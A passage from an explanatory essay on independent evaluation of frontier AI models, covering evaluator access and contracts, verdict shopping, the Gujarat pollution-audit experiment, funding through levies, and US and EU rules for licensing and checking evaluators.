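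METR lacks the legal backing that bank examiners have. A bank can't turn its examiners away, and its regulator can fine it or order it to change its practices. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. It can publish a warning, but it can't force Anthropic to delay a model or hand over a document. METR's influence therefore comes mainly from publishing, which it is freer to do than bank examiners, whose reports generally stay confidential.

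The small staff is another weakness. In comments collected by Global Security Mag, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs pointed out that large banks get teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He thinks six people would spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents.

A rough calculation supports him. Anthropic's review of its cyber tests covered 141,006 runs, of which six reached real organisations. If METR's six staff worked on this full time and each read 40 transcripts a day, they would need about 588 working days, or well over two years, to read them all. They could read a random sample of 5,000 in about a month, but that sample would have only about a one-in-five chance of including any of the six runs.

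The team could have AI agents do the reading, as the researchers did at OpenAI. But according to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of those researchers, wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". If the developer also supplied the agents, its own product would select the evidence the evaluator saw.

Rotating evaluators between AI developers is harder than rotating bank examiners, whom a regulator can move between banks with little risk to either bank. AI developers worry that an evaluator who moves will take secrets along. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture partly for this reason, so evaluators who rotate between developers may see less at each. Rotating staff within one evaluation organisation would be easier, though METR would need many more cleared people than its current six.

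Long stays also increase the risk of capture, in which an examiner gradually adopts the views of the company it examines. METR has admitted to softening its approach to keep good relations with companies, even though it had far less contact with them than an embedded evaluator would. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has drawbacks.

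In at least one case, however, public criticism did not end an evaluator's relationship with a developer. In May METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR criticised the size and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. METR had not asked Anthropic to stop or delay anything, though.

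### What the contract should contain

A contract for an embedded evaluation can't give the evaluator a bank regulator's legal powers, but it can address most of the other problems. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising the work around the developer's safety claims, which the evaluator tries to verify or refute. This gives the evaluator a clear task. The evaluator should also be free to add questions, because a developer can avoid an awkward subject by making no claims about it.

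| Clause | Sign that it has failed |
| --- | --- |
| The evaluator chooses its questions and methods and may follow up unexpected findings | The report covers only subjects that the developer proposed |
| The contract lists everything the evaluator can't see, and the developer gives written reasons for any other refusal | New exclusions appear after a worrying finding, or important records arrive at the end of the visit |
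| Any employee may speak to the evaluator privately, and the developer may not punish them for it | Employees ask for permission first, or stop volunteering information |
| The evaluator's staff don't build or repair what they assess | The evaluator praises a safeguard that it helped to design |
| Redactions fall into agreed categories, and the evaluator can mark each one and object to it | A conclusion remains in the report but the evidence for it is missing |
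| The evaluator publishes on a fixed date after one round of comments | The date passes while the developer asks for further changes |
| The developer answers each finding in writing before it makes a related release decision | The same unanswered finding appears in the next report |
| If the arrangement ends early, both parties announce it and the evaluator may publish what it has found | An assessment that the developer announced produces neither a report nor an explanation |
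| The evaluator's staff rotate, and they wait before taking a job with the developer | The leader of the assessment joins the developer soon after a favourable report |

Readers can see some of these signs, such as a missed publication date, but not a refused request or an employee's decision to keep quiet. The evaluator should therefore include a short account of its access in every report, stating how many requests it made, how many the developer refused, and what the refused requests were about. If the developer refused three of 60 requests, and all three were about customer data, there would be no cause for concern. If it refused 15, mostly about the same training run, readers would know where the evaluator had been unable to look.

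## Choosing and paying the evaluator

The public record can mislead if the developer chose an evaluator for its leniency, even if that evaluator had full access and freedom to publish. The party that selects and pays the evaluator can skew that record without changing the test items, the harness or the pass mark. It can drop an evaluator whose last report was harsh, or commission several reports and publish only the one it likes.

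### Shopping for a verdict

Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw, and each of three evaluators has a 0.3 chance of missing the flaw and passing the model. A developer that hires one of them and publishes whatever it finds gets a favourable report with probability 0.3. If the developer tries up to three evaluators and publishes only a favourable report, the probability is

1 − (1 − 0.3)³ = 1 − 0.343 ≈ 0.66

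No evaluator in this example is dishonest. The bias comes entirely from the developer's choice of what to publish.

To calculate the effect on readers, suppose that half of all models have such a flaw and that a sound model passes each evaluator with probability 0.9.

| What the reader knows | Chance that the model is flawed |
| --- | --- |
| One evaluator passed it, and the developer would have published either result | 25% |
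| One evaluator passed it, and the developer would have tried up to three | 40% |
| Two evaluators failed it before another passed it | 94% |

The calculation assumes that the evaluators make independent errors. If all three use similar methods, they will tend to miss the same flaws, and trying all three gains the developer less. But real evaluators also differ in strictness, and a developer that has worked with them may know which is the most lenient. If their chances of passing the flawed model are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is still 0.3, but a developer that goes straight to the most lenient evaluator gets a pass 60% of the time, with no unfavourable report to hide.

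A public register of evaluations, with each entry made before testing starts, would expose missing reports. By contrast, METR's 2026 project with four developers allowed a company to leave without anyone announcing that it had taken part. A register can't stop a developer from choosing a lenient evaluator, so someone other than the developer has to make that choice.

### What happened with credit ratings

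*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares today's evaluation market to the credit rating market before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid rating agencies to judge how safe their securities were, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Securities backed by risky mortgages received top ratings, investors relied on those ratings, and the securities lost their value when the housing market collapsed.

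The collapse doesn't prove that the fees were to blame. An agency that honestly underestimated how many homeowners would default would also have rated too generously. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite two studies that come closer to separating these explanations:

- Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams inside one agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the teams predicted later downgrades. At least some people at the agency could apparently do better.
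- Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Neither study assigned the payment model at random, and companies that bring an agency a lot of business may differ from others in ways that affect their ratings.

Defenders of letting companies pay usually argue that a credit rating agency known for inaccurate ratings will lose customers. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in a market with a few large firms, but they argue that recent US history shows it isn't enough without regulatory oversight. Reputation may be an even weaker check on AI evaluators, because a dangerous ability they miss may stay hidden for years, whereas an inaccurate credit rating is exposed when the borrower defaults.

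One partial remedy is to make the fee independent of the verdict. In 2008 New York's attorney general and the credit rating agencies agreed that clients would pay for ratings upfront. An agency then has less reason to please a client to collect its fee, but the client can still choose another agency next time.

Fees for other work can have the same effect. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that the auditor Arthur Andersen earned millions from consulting for Enron and ignored signs of fraud. Accenture's other business with Anthropic raises a similar concern.

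### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that the way auditors are chosen and paid changes what they report comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to send the state regulator a yearly audit by a private firm that they hire and pay. The firm visits three times a year to measure air and water pollution.

The system had formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify dishonest ones, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

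Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the rules for about half of the 473 eligible plants in two regions. The other plants continued to hire their own auditors. The new rules, which applied in 2009 and 2010, had four parts:

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to use it.
2. **Payment from a central pool.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from money raised for the study. This covered the average cost of an audit and left a modest profit.
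3. **Re-checks.** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings at the same places, typically about ten days later and without warning.
4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter received 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups:

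| | Plant hired the auditor | Auditor assigned and paid from the pool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 28.8% | 5.4% |
| Airborne-particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne-particle readings just under the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Auditors under the old rules seem to have invented readings that made a plant look compliant but not suspiciously clean. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though the excess of readings just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it) shows that some false reporting continued.

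Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. The improvement therefore can't be explained by more honest firms joining the scheme. This matters when a developer defends its choice of evaluator by citing the evaluator's reputation.

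About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants influenced the average. Capping the most extreme readings reduced the estimated fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although the researchers had reason to think those readings were genuine.

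The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator mostly kept its harshest penalties for those plants, threatening closure or cutting off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under 1.5 times the limit. Honest reports apparently reduced pollution where the regulator was likely to act on them.

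### Which parts worked, and what carries over to AI

Every plant under the new rules got all of the changes, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The pollution that auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy pay began, which is some evidence that the pay had an effect. But nobody randomised the timing, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the rise.

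Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could take a bribe on top of the higher fee. Re-checks achieve little if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. Random assignment needs a fee that covers the cost of the work. This reasoning is convincing and suggests that an AI scheme that copies only the central pool would achieve much less than the full package did.

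The effect would probably be smaller in AI evaluation. Gujarat's auditors were apparently making up numbers, and there is no sign that AI evaluators do this. They are more likely to use a weak harness or interpret an ambiguous result generously, which leaves less room for improvement.

Re-checking an evaluator's results is also harder for AI. The colleges and the auditors measured the same pollutants by the same standard procedure, so a large gap was good evidence of a false report. Two evaluators of a frontier model may disagree because they chose different tools or budgets. Paying evaluators for accuracy would then be unfair, unless they were examining models whose faults someone already knew.

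Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the first year, 42 audit firms, so each auditor's record built up quickly. If a fund repeated a random 20% of AI assessments, an evaluator that did four a year would have a 59% chance of having at least one of them repeated. It would make more sense to repeat a small part of every important assessment. For example, the institute in the cyber evaluation could repeat ten of its 40 networks.

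The experiment also lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could fade, for instance if the people doing the re-checks began to collude with the auditors.

### Four ways to pay for AI evaluation

In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian says of the evaluators that "you need a viable business model for this". The main candidates are these:

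| Source of money | Who chooses the evaluator | Main pressure on the evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Developer | Winning the next contract |
| Donors | The evaluator offers, and the developer accepts or refuses | Donors' interests, and the developer's goodwill |
| Government | Government agency | The agency's budget and priorities |
| Compulsory levy on developers | Fund administrator | Satisfying the administrator |

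In the simplest model, the developer pays the evaluator. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the Illinois law SB 315 will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and to publish summaries. The law makes it hard to avoid an audit, but a developer that commissions its own can still look for a lenient auditor.

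A company can pay for an evaluation without choosing the evaluator. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, can order a review of a financial firm by an outside "skilled person" and appoint the reviewer itself, while the firm pays. It can also let the firm appoint the reviewer, which brings back part of the conflict of interest.

**Donors pay.** Besides refusing payment from AI companies, METR turns down donations made by frontier companies' employees or at their direction (*Why donate?*). In August 2026, it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Its listed supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

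That is enough money for METR to turn down a developer's terms and still pay its staff. But METR can't be sure its donors will be as generous in a few years, and other evaluators may not raise as much. A donor-funded evaluator also needs the developer's consent, so the developer still has some choice over who tests its model.

When the government pays, an agency can choose the evaluator without asking the developer, and the agency has no product to sell. The European Commission pays a consortium this way to help it monitor chemical and biological risks. Thurnherr and colleagues note that public agencies tend to be cautious with taxpayers' money and can be slow to build skills in a new field. A new government can also cut the budget, and taxpayers would be paying to check products whose profits go to the developers.

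### A compulsory fund

A levy keeps the cost with the developers and takes the choice away from them. Kalkar and colleagues describe how one could work for independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside bodies licensed to verify claims about AI systems:

1. A law obliges companies to pay in advance. Fees follow a sliding scale that reflects the expected work, such as how many families of models a company has and how complicated they are to assess. A publicly accountable body approves the fees and the budget.
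2. A fund administrator collects the money. It operates under the body that decides which organisations qualify as IVOs but has separate governance, in which neither companies nor evaluators take part.
3. Qualified evaluators bid by submitting a plan for the assessment. A committee with fixed terms and conflict-of-interest rules looks at their competence, security and capacity, and compares prices only among bids that are good enough. If several qualify, it can rotate the work or hold a competition.
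4. The company may object to an evaluator that has a documented conflict or lacks a qualification, but it can't pick one.
5. The administrator pays when the evaluator reaches agreed milestones, such as finishing data collection and submitting the final assessment. A favourable result earns nothing extra, and neither does a longer list of failures. The administrator doesn't need to see the findings at all.

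The fund has five accounts. One pays for the main assessments, and another is a protected reserve for repeat tests and incident response. The other three cover shared methods and new evaluators, public reporting, and administration.

The reserve pays for repeat assessments, which serve the same purpose as Gujarat's re-checks. The fund releases the money when documented evidence or risk meets conditions set in advance, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto a repeat. The reserve needs protection because it is the easiest money to divert to other expenses. Suppose the fund pays for 24 assessments a year at $1 million each and reserves $4.8 million to repeat one in five. If the main assessments run 20% over budget, covering the overrun would use up the whole reserve.

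The right to object needs limits too. With the three evaluators who have a 60%, 20% and 10% chance of passing a flawed model, random assignment gives the developer a 30% chance of a pass. Getting the strictest evaluator disqualified raises that chance to 40%, and removing the two strictest raises it to 60%. Someone other than the developer should therefore rule on each objection, and the fund should publish the ruling.

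Kalkar and colleagues rely on competitive selection or rotation, whereas the Gujarat experiment used a lottery. A committee that compares bids can find better specialists, but companies have more opportunity to lobby it. The fund could get most of both benefits by letting the committee decide which evaluators are competent and then drawing one of them at random.

Collecting fees from companies to fund oversight has good precedents. American public companies pay compulsory fees to support the board that oversees their auditors, and since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that fund the US regulator's review of their products. Fewer precedents exist for preventing companies from choosing their own auditors. The companies that support the accounting board still hire their own, and in every market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

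Voluntary funds are easier to start but depend on the payer's goodwill. Meta gave an initial $130 million over six years to the trust that funds its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on user content. Meta can't take the money back, but the board relies on the company for more. A better model is the German boiler-inspection association that Koivula and Tlaie describe. More than 20 entrepreneurs founded it after a fatal explosion in 1865. It insured boilers as well as inspecting them, so it had a financial reason to be strict. A similar arrangement for AI could work for ordinary damage, but no insurer could cover a catastrophe.

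The proposal comes from people with ties to evaluation organisations, a sector that would gain from a compulsory fund. The design is also untested, and several of the bodies it needs don't exist yet.

### Objections to assigning evaluators

A fund can only assign evaluators if there are enough qualified people to do the work. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. In a narrow field such as virology, perhaps two or three organisations could assess a frontier model, and some may have conflicts of interest.

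Assignment still helps when few evaluators are qualified. A random choice between two prevents the developer from always taking the more lenient one. If only one is qualified, assignment makes no difference, but the central payment and the reserve still help. Kalkar and colleagues would use part of the fund to train new evaluators. Where no single organisation has all the skills, they would let several work together, with one remaining responsible. Relieving the shortage this way would take years, so a levy should start with the few models where a wrong verdict would do the most harm.

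Developers could also reasonably complain that a new evaluator will waste time learning how their systems work, when one that already knows their tools could go deeper in the same number of days. Duflo and colleagues recognise this problem in financial auditing, where learning a client's books takes time, and suggest assignments longer than a year. For frontier models, a two- or three-year assignment would cover several releases. The developer should have no say in whether it is renewed, or the evaluator would again have a reason to please it.

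An evaluator funded by donors may not be independent of them. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that several of METR's main funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into AI's dangers. METR's critics can therefore question its independence from donors as well as from developers. METR states its outlook openly in its mission statement, which says that humanity could lose control of AI systems.

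Such donors would be more likely to push an evaluator towards alarm than towards leniency, which makes the bias easier to correct. A developer that receives an unfair warning has the model, the staff and the motive to rebut it, while few outsiders can challenge unwarranted reassurance. Donors may have more influence over which dangers anyone tests for. A grant for research on loss of control won't fund a study of how a model treats job applicants. Kalkar and colleagues propose that lawmakers decide which risks need an outside assessment, and they admit that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify than financial ones. A fixed pass mark and published methods would at least let people who distrust the donors check the work.

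Dependence on free access to models is the hardest to remove. A fund could pay for the tokens that companies now give METR, but it couldn't buy access to an unreleased model that the developer doesn't want to share.

A law that creates a levy should also require developers to give the assigned evaluator the access it needs. Kalkar and colleagues want an arbitration authority to make binding decisions in disputes over access. They would also let an evaluator report insufficient evidence as a valid finding, so that a developer can't pass by withholding information. Under that rule, if a developer refused to provide a version of its model without safeguards, the evaluator would state publicly that the developer's claim could not be verified. Customers and regulators could then take that into account.

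## Supervising the evaluators

A public fund can stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators, but someone still has to decide which evaluators are good enough and notice when one does bad work. Some American states have begun to give that job to a government agency. Official approval as an IVO is usually called designation.

### Why the licensing body should not evaluate

Suppose an agency designates evaluators and also tests models itself. It finds a new model safe, but then an evaluator it designated reports that the model could help someone make a dangerous virus. The agency has to judge whether the evaluator did its work properly. If it did, the agency's own test missed the danger, so the agency has a reason to find fault with the evaluator. The agency would also compete with evaluators for staff, and nobody could take away its licence if its tests were poor.

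Kalkar and colleagues therefore argue that the designating body should not conduct evaluations. Older systems follow the same rule. Under ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for organisations that accredit laboratories, an accreditor may not offer the services it accredits. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of American public companies, inspects audits but doesn't conduct them.

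A federal discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would break the rule by having the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) issue most licences for evaluators of frontier models. CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, also tests models. Congress could put the licensing in a separate office and let evaluators appeal to someone outside CAISI, but giving the job to another body would be simpler.

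A designating body that never tests anything may struggle to recognise good testing, especially while so few people know how to evaluate AI models. It could use peer review, as the American nonprofit ABET does to accredit engineering degrees. Experienced evaluators could be borrowed for a review, as long as they don't judge their direct competitors.

### Dividing up the supervision

Kalkar and colleagues would divide the supervision among several bodies, many of which don't exist yet:

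| Body | Job | Similar practice elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standards-setting body | Sets minimum requirements for test design, methods and reports | International standards for laboratories |
| Validation institution | Tests whether a method measures what it is supposed to | Scientific reviews of forensic methods |
| Certification body | Certifies individual evaluators | Privacy professionals' certificates, which they renew every two years |
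| Designating body | Approves organisations for particular kinds of work, reviews them and suspends bad ones | ABET and the PCAOB |
| Arbitration authority | Makes binding decisions in disputes over access | EU rules on researchers' access to data from online platforms |
| Second-review panel | Re-examines a disputed finding | "Skilled person" reviews of British financial firms |

Validation needs separate attention because a competent evaluator can apply a bad method correctly. For example, a model's score on written virology questions may poorly predict how much it would help a beginner in a laboratory. A validation institution could test this with an experiment. American nuclear regulators similarly expect developers to check computer models of reactor accidents against experimental data.

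In the health ministry's virology test, the arrangement would work roughly like this:

1. The evaluator submits a plan before testing starts and asks to fine-tune the model. The designating body decides whether that access is proportionate to the question.
2. The developer objects and proposes an alternative, such as log-probabilities.
3. If the two can't agree, the arbitration authority decides.
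4. The evaluator reports that the model fails. The developer can fix the problem and have the model retested, or dispute the finding.
5. If the developer disputes the answer key, a panel of designated evaluators that took no part in the original test gives a second opinion. The fund's protected reserve pays for it.
6. Any disagreement that remains stays visible in the record.

The first step creates a conflict of interest. If the designating body refuses an evaluator access and the evaluator then misses a danger, the same body later reviews the quality of the evaluator's work. It would be better to leave every contested access decision to the arbitration authority. The second-review panel has a more practical problem, because in a field as small as virology, the second opinion may come from the evaluator's closest rival or from a group that shares its blind spots.

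Financial auditing divides supervision among fewer bodies. The PCAOB registers audit firms, writes the standards they follow, inspects their work and disciplines them. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises the PCAOB and approves its standards and budget. Auditing is therefore a good precedent for keeping supervisors out of evaluation, but a much weaker one for giving each supervisory task to a separate body. A country with few experts could reasonably start with two or three bodies and split them later.

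### What the laws require

As of October 2026, no American state combines mandatory evaluation with officially approved evaluators. Illinois requires audits but doesn't designate auditors. California and Connecticut are setting up ways to approve evaluators, but developers don't have to hire them.

| Measure | Status | Is evaluation compulsory? | Who approves evaluators? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
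| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026; criteria due by January 2028 | No | Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | Became law on 9 September 2026; applies from January 2029 | No, but auditors must register | The same agency keeps the register |
| Illinois SB 315 | Became law in July 2026; audits start in January 2028 | Yes, every year for large frontier developers | Nobody; the developer hires the auditor |
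| Connecticut HB 5222 | Became law in May 2026 | No, it sets up a pilot | Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five organisations |
| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in July 2026 | Would be, every six months for very large developers | Department of Commerce |
| EU Code of Practice | Applies to companies that sign it | Expected of signatories, with exceptions | Nobody; the developer appoints the evaluator |
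| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | No | Nobody announced |

California's independence rules are the most detailed of these. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) bars an IVO from depending on the assessed company for its operations or management. The company can still pay the IVO at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. An IVO can lose its designation over conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records or cybersecurity lapses.

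If a company is sued over harm from an AI system, it can also present an audit that followed the state's standards as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. Connecticut similarly offers verified companies "evidentiary support" in civil cases, according to Kalkar and colleagues' summary. These provisions give companies a reason to volunteer for an evaluation, but they also make a lenient evaluator more valuable to them.

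From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or conducts audits of an AI company's compliance with California law to register. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor can't assess a system or control that it helped to build. It also can't assign anyone to an audit who had significant responsibility at the company for the subject of that audit during the previous 12 months. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law only forbids seeking or accepting a job during the audit, so an auditor could accept one the day after it ends.

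Illinois requires developers to have an audit but gives them some choice of auditor. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, which can't depend on the result. But the audit covers compliance with the law, which is different from testing the model. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, the official text, lists the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks as one subject of a developer's safety framework. An auditor might therefore confirm that a developer followed its framework without independently checking what the model can do.

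The Illinois attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, which was published before the bill became law. That maximum is small for a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, though a public finding of non-compliance would probably cost it more.

Connecticut lets its consumer protection department approve the pilot's evaluators but has another body, the IMRP, evaluate the pilot, so the department doesn't judge its own programme (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). In California, an earlier draft of SB 813, described in the California Assembly's *SB 813*, would have created a separate AI standards and safety commission. The final law has no such commission, so the state's agency both identifies the standards and decides who meets them.

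The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act would be the strictest of the American measures because it combines compulsory assessment with licensed evaluators. CAISI would develop the evaluation standards, and its parent department, Commerce, would license the evaluators. In October 2026, Kalkar and colleagues still listed the bill as only introduced. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. Even an assessment every six months could miss a lot, because leading companies average about two months between model releases, so a developer could release three models between assessments.

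The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risks. They don't have to do this if a model is similar to one already known to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

The Code requires developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues point out that this can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. They believe these three standards correspond to their access levels AL1 to AL3, but the Code doesn't define access levels. So a developer that offers only a model's outputs and an evaluator that wants the model's activations could both cite the Code.

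The White House accord, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, is much weaker. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". Kalkar and colleagues worry that this kind of self-regulation "risks cheapening IVOs". The concern is reasonable because customers may not know the difference between an auditor that a regulator approved and one that a company picked for itself.

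### Checking the evaluators' work

An evaluator can meet every condition for a licence and still write false reports. To catch this, a supervisor can repeat some evaluations at random. If it repeats a share *r* of all evaluations, an evaluator that falsifies *n* reports escapes with probability

(1 − *r*)ⁿ

If a supervisor repeats 10% of evaluations at random, an evaluator who falsifies ten reports has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of escaping detection. The supervisor would have to repeat about 26% of evaluations to cut that chance to 5%. Both figures assume that a repeat always exposes a false report. If it does so only 70% of the time, the evaluator's chance of escaping a 10% re-check rises to 0.93¹⁰, or about 48%.

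A small chance of punishment can still deter cheating if the penalty is large. Suppose an evaluator gains $200,000 from one falsified report and would lose $3 million if it lost its licence. With a 10% chance of losing its licence, the expected loss is $300,000, so cheating doesn't pay. With a 7% chance, the expected loss is $210,000 and the deterrent almost disappears.

Purely random selection also wastes some effort on evaluations that matter little. Kalkar and colleagues would combine random checks with reviews of high-stakes evaluations and of cases that draw credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusions were unsupported would have to redo the analysis or testing at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, it would get no new work while the designating body reviewed its licence.

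A blind proficiency test can catch errors that repeating an evaluation would miss because both evaluators make them. The supervisor already knows the right answer, and the evaluator doesn't know it is taking a test. Forensic laboratories use proficiency tests, and Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing them into AI evaluators' ordinary work where possible. A supervisor could plant a fault in a model, as TrojAI's testers did with backdoors, and send the model to the evaluator as a normal assignment.

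If the pass mark is eight of ten planted faults, an evaluator that finds 90% of such faults would pass about 93% of the time, and one that finds half would pass about 5%. Some of the models should have no planted fault, or an evaluator could pass by declaring every model dangerous. The hard part is keeping the test blind, because evaluators know which developers are about to release a model and may recognise a familiar open-weight model under another name. A frontier developer could supply a more convincing model, but it would then know which evaluation was the test.

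Disclosure is a cheaper check on conflicts of interest. SB 813 requires an IVO to report each year any changes in its funding or governance that affect its independence. AB 1405 will let anyone report misconduct by a registered auditor and will protect the auditor's staff if they do so. But disclosure achieves little if nobody acts on it. Under AEF-1, for example, people should take no part in evaluating a developer if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it. A supervisor could compare evaluators' disclosures with their staff lists to see whether those people stepped aside.

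Reports should also state what the evaluator couldn't examine. AB 1405 requires registered auditors to list anything within the audit's scope that they didn't assess and any important gaps in their evidence or access. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's standards instead.

Sometimes the audited organisation doesn't have the missing evidence. Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside software supplier, FAST Enterprises, for data about its automated system. When the state's auditor asked for that data, the agency failed to provide it completely or on time. A company that uses a frontier model could depend on the model's developer in the same way, so Kalkar and colleagues want the law to require developers to share information with evaluators of products built on their models.

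AB 1405 requires auditors to give their report to the audited company, so the public may never see the list of gaps. Kalkar and colleagues would send the full report to the company and the designating body, and to the relevant regulator or court if the company has to correct something. Insurers, companies that use the model and bodies that settle disputes would get the parts relevant to them. The public would get a short statement of the scope, the overall result and its limitations, plus anonymous statistics across many evaluations. METR and SecureBio already often publish more than this, and a licensing scheme should not give them a reason to publish less.

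### Objections to a licensing system

Licensing can protect established firms. A small research group may run excellent tests but be unable to afford a compliance department, and a cap on the number of licences, such as Connecticut's limit of five, leaves little room for newcomers. California's exemption for accountants also helps large accounting firms, which already follow the professional standards that the law accepts. Another danger is that licensed evaluators all think alike. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers who warn that evaluators and developers' staff share social circles and ideas about risk.

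They propose to scale the requirements to an evaluator's size and to license organisations for narrow categories of work. A small group could then be licensed for biology tests alone, and document its methods and conflicts of interest without hiring a compliance team. These measures would help newcomers get licences but wouldn't require developers or funds to hire them. Quality reviews would therefore have to influence who gets the work, as Kalkar and colleagues recommend.

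The opposite worry is that the standard will be too low. The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging auditors, according to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal. It warned that a register without them would lead to poor audits and distrust. This is a real problem because registration requires auditors to describe their methods but not to show that they work. Lawmakers gave the state more time by moving the start from 2027 to 2029, and the final law requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards where these exist. When critics in Illinois raised similar doubts, the lawmaker Daniel Didech replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the audits. He may be right about checking a company's paperwork, but finding a frontier model's hidden abilities takes rarer skills.

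If regulators write detailed standards, they may lock in immature methods. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that experts from ten governments agree that evaluations need clear objectives and that others should be able to repeat them. The experts haven't agreed on how flexible report templates should be, or on the best way to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it. A rule that fixed today's method for testing models could leave dangerous combinations of models and tools untested for years.

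Kalkar and colleagues would phase in requirements as researchers validate the methods, and have evaluators disclose when no reliable method exists. SB 813 requires California's agency to review its criteria regularly. An Ohio bill from December 2025 would let the state revoke an evaluator's licence if its methods became obsolete. The most sensible rules to adopt now are those that would remain useful whichever tests turn out to work best, such as a dated plan, a full record of runs and a ban on payment by result.

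The last objection is about which harms the system covers. Most American proposals for frontier models focus on catastrophes. Anthropic sent Congress a narrower draft bill, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. According to Kalkar and colleagues, such a risk means a biological weapon, cyberattack or loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A hiring system that wrongly rejected thousands of applicants would probably never meet that test.

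Kalkar and colleagues would decide which systems need evaluation by how people use them. A model might need it when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. Two of the paper's four authors run a project on testing AI in everyday use, so they have an interest in a broader remit, but the argument doesn't depend on that. The main difficulty is the shortage of evaluators. If a few dozen organisations had to check every hiring tool as well as every frontier model, they would do both badly. Employment and consumer regulators can already investigate many everyday harms, whereas few existing bodies can test whether a model could help someone make a virus. It would make sense to begin compulsory evaluation with the most severe risks, but to license evaluators by category from the start so that other evaluators can train for the everyday ones.

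### Questions for readers of an evaluation

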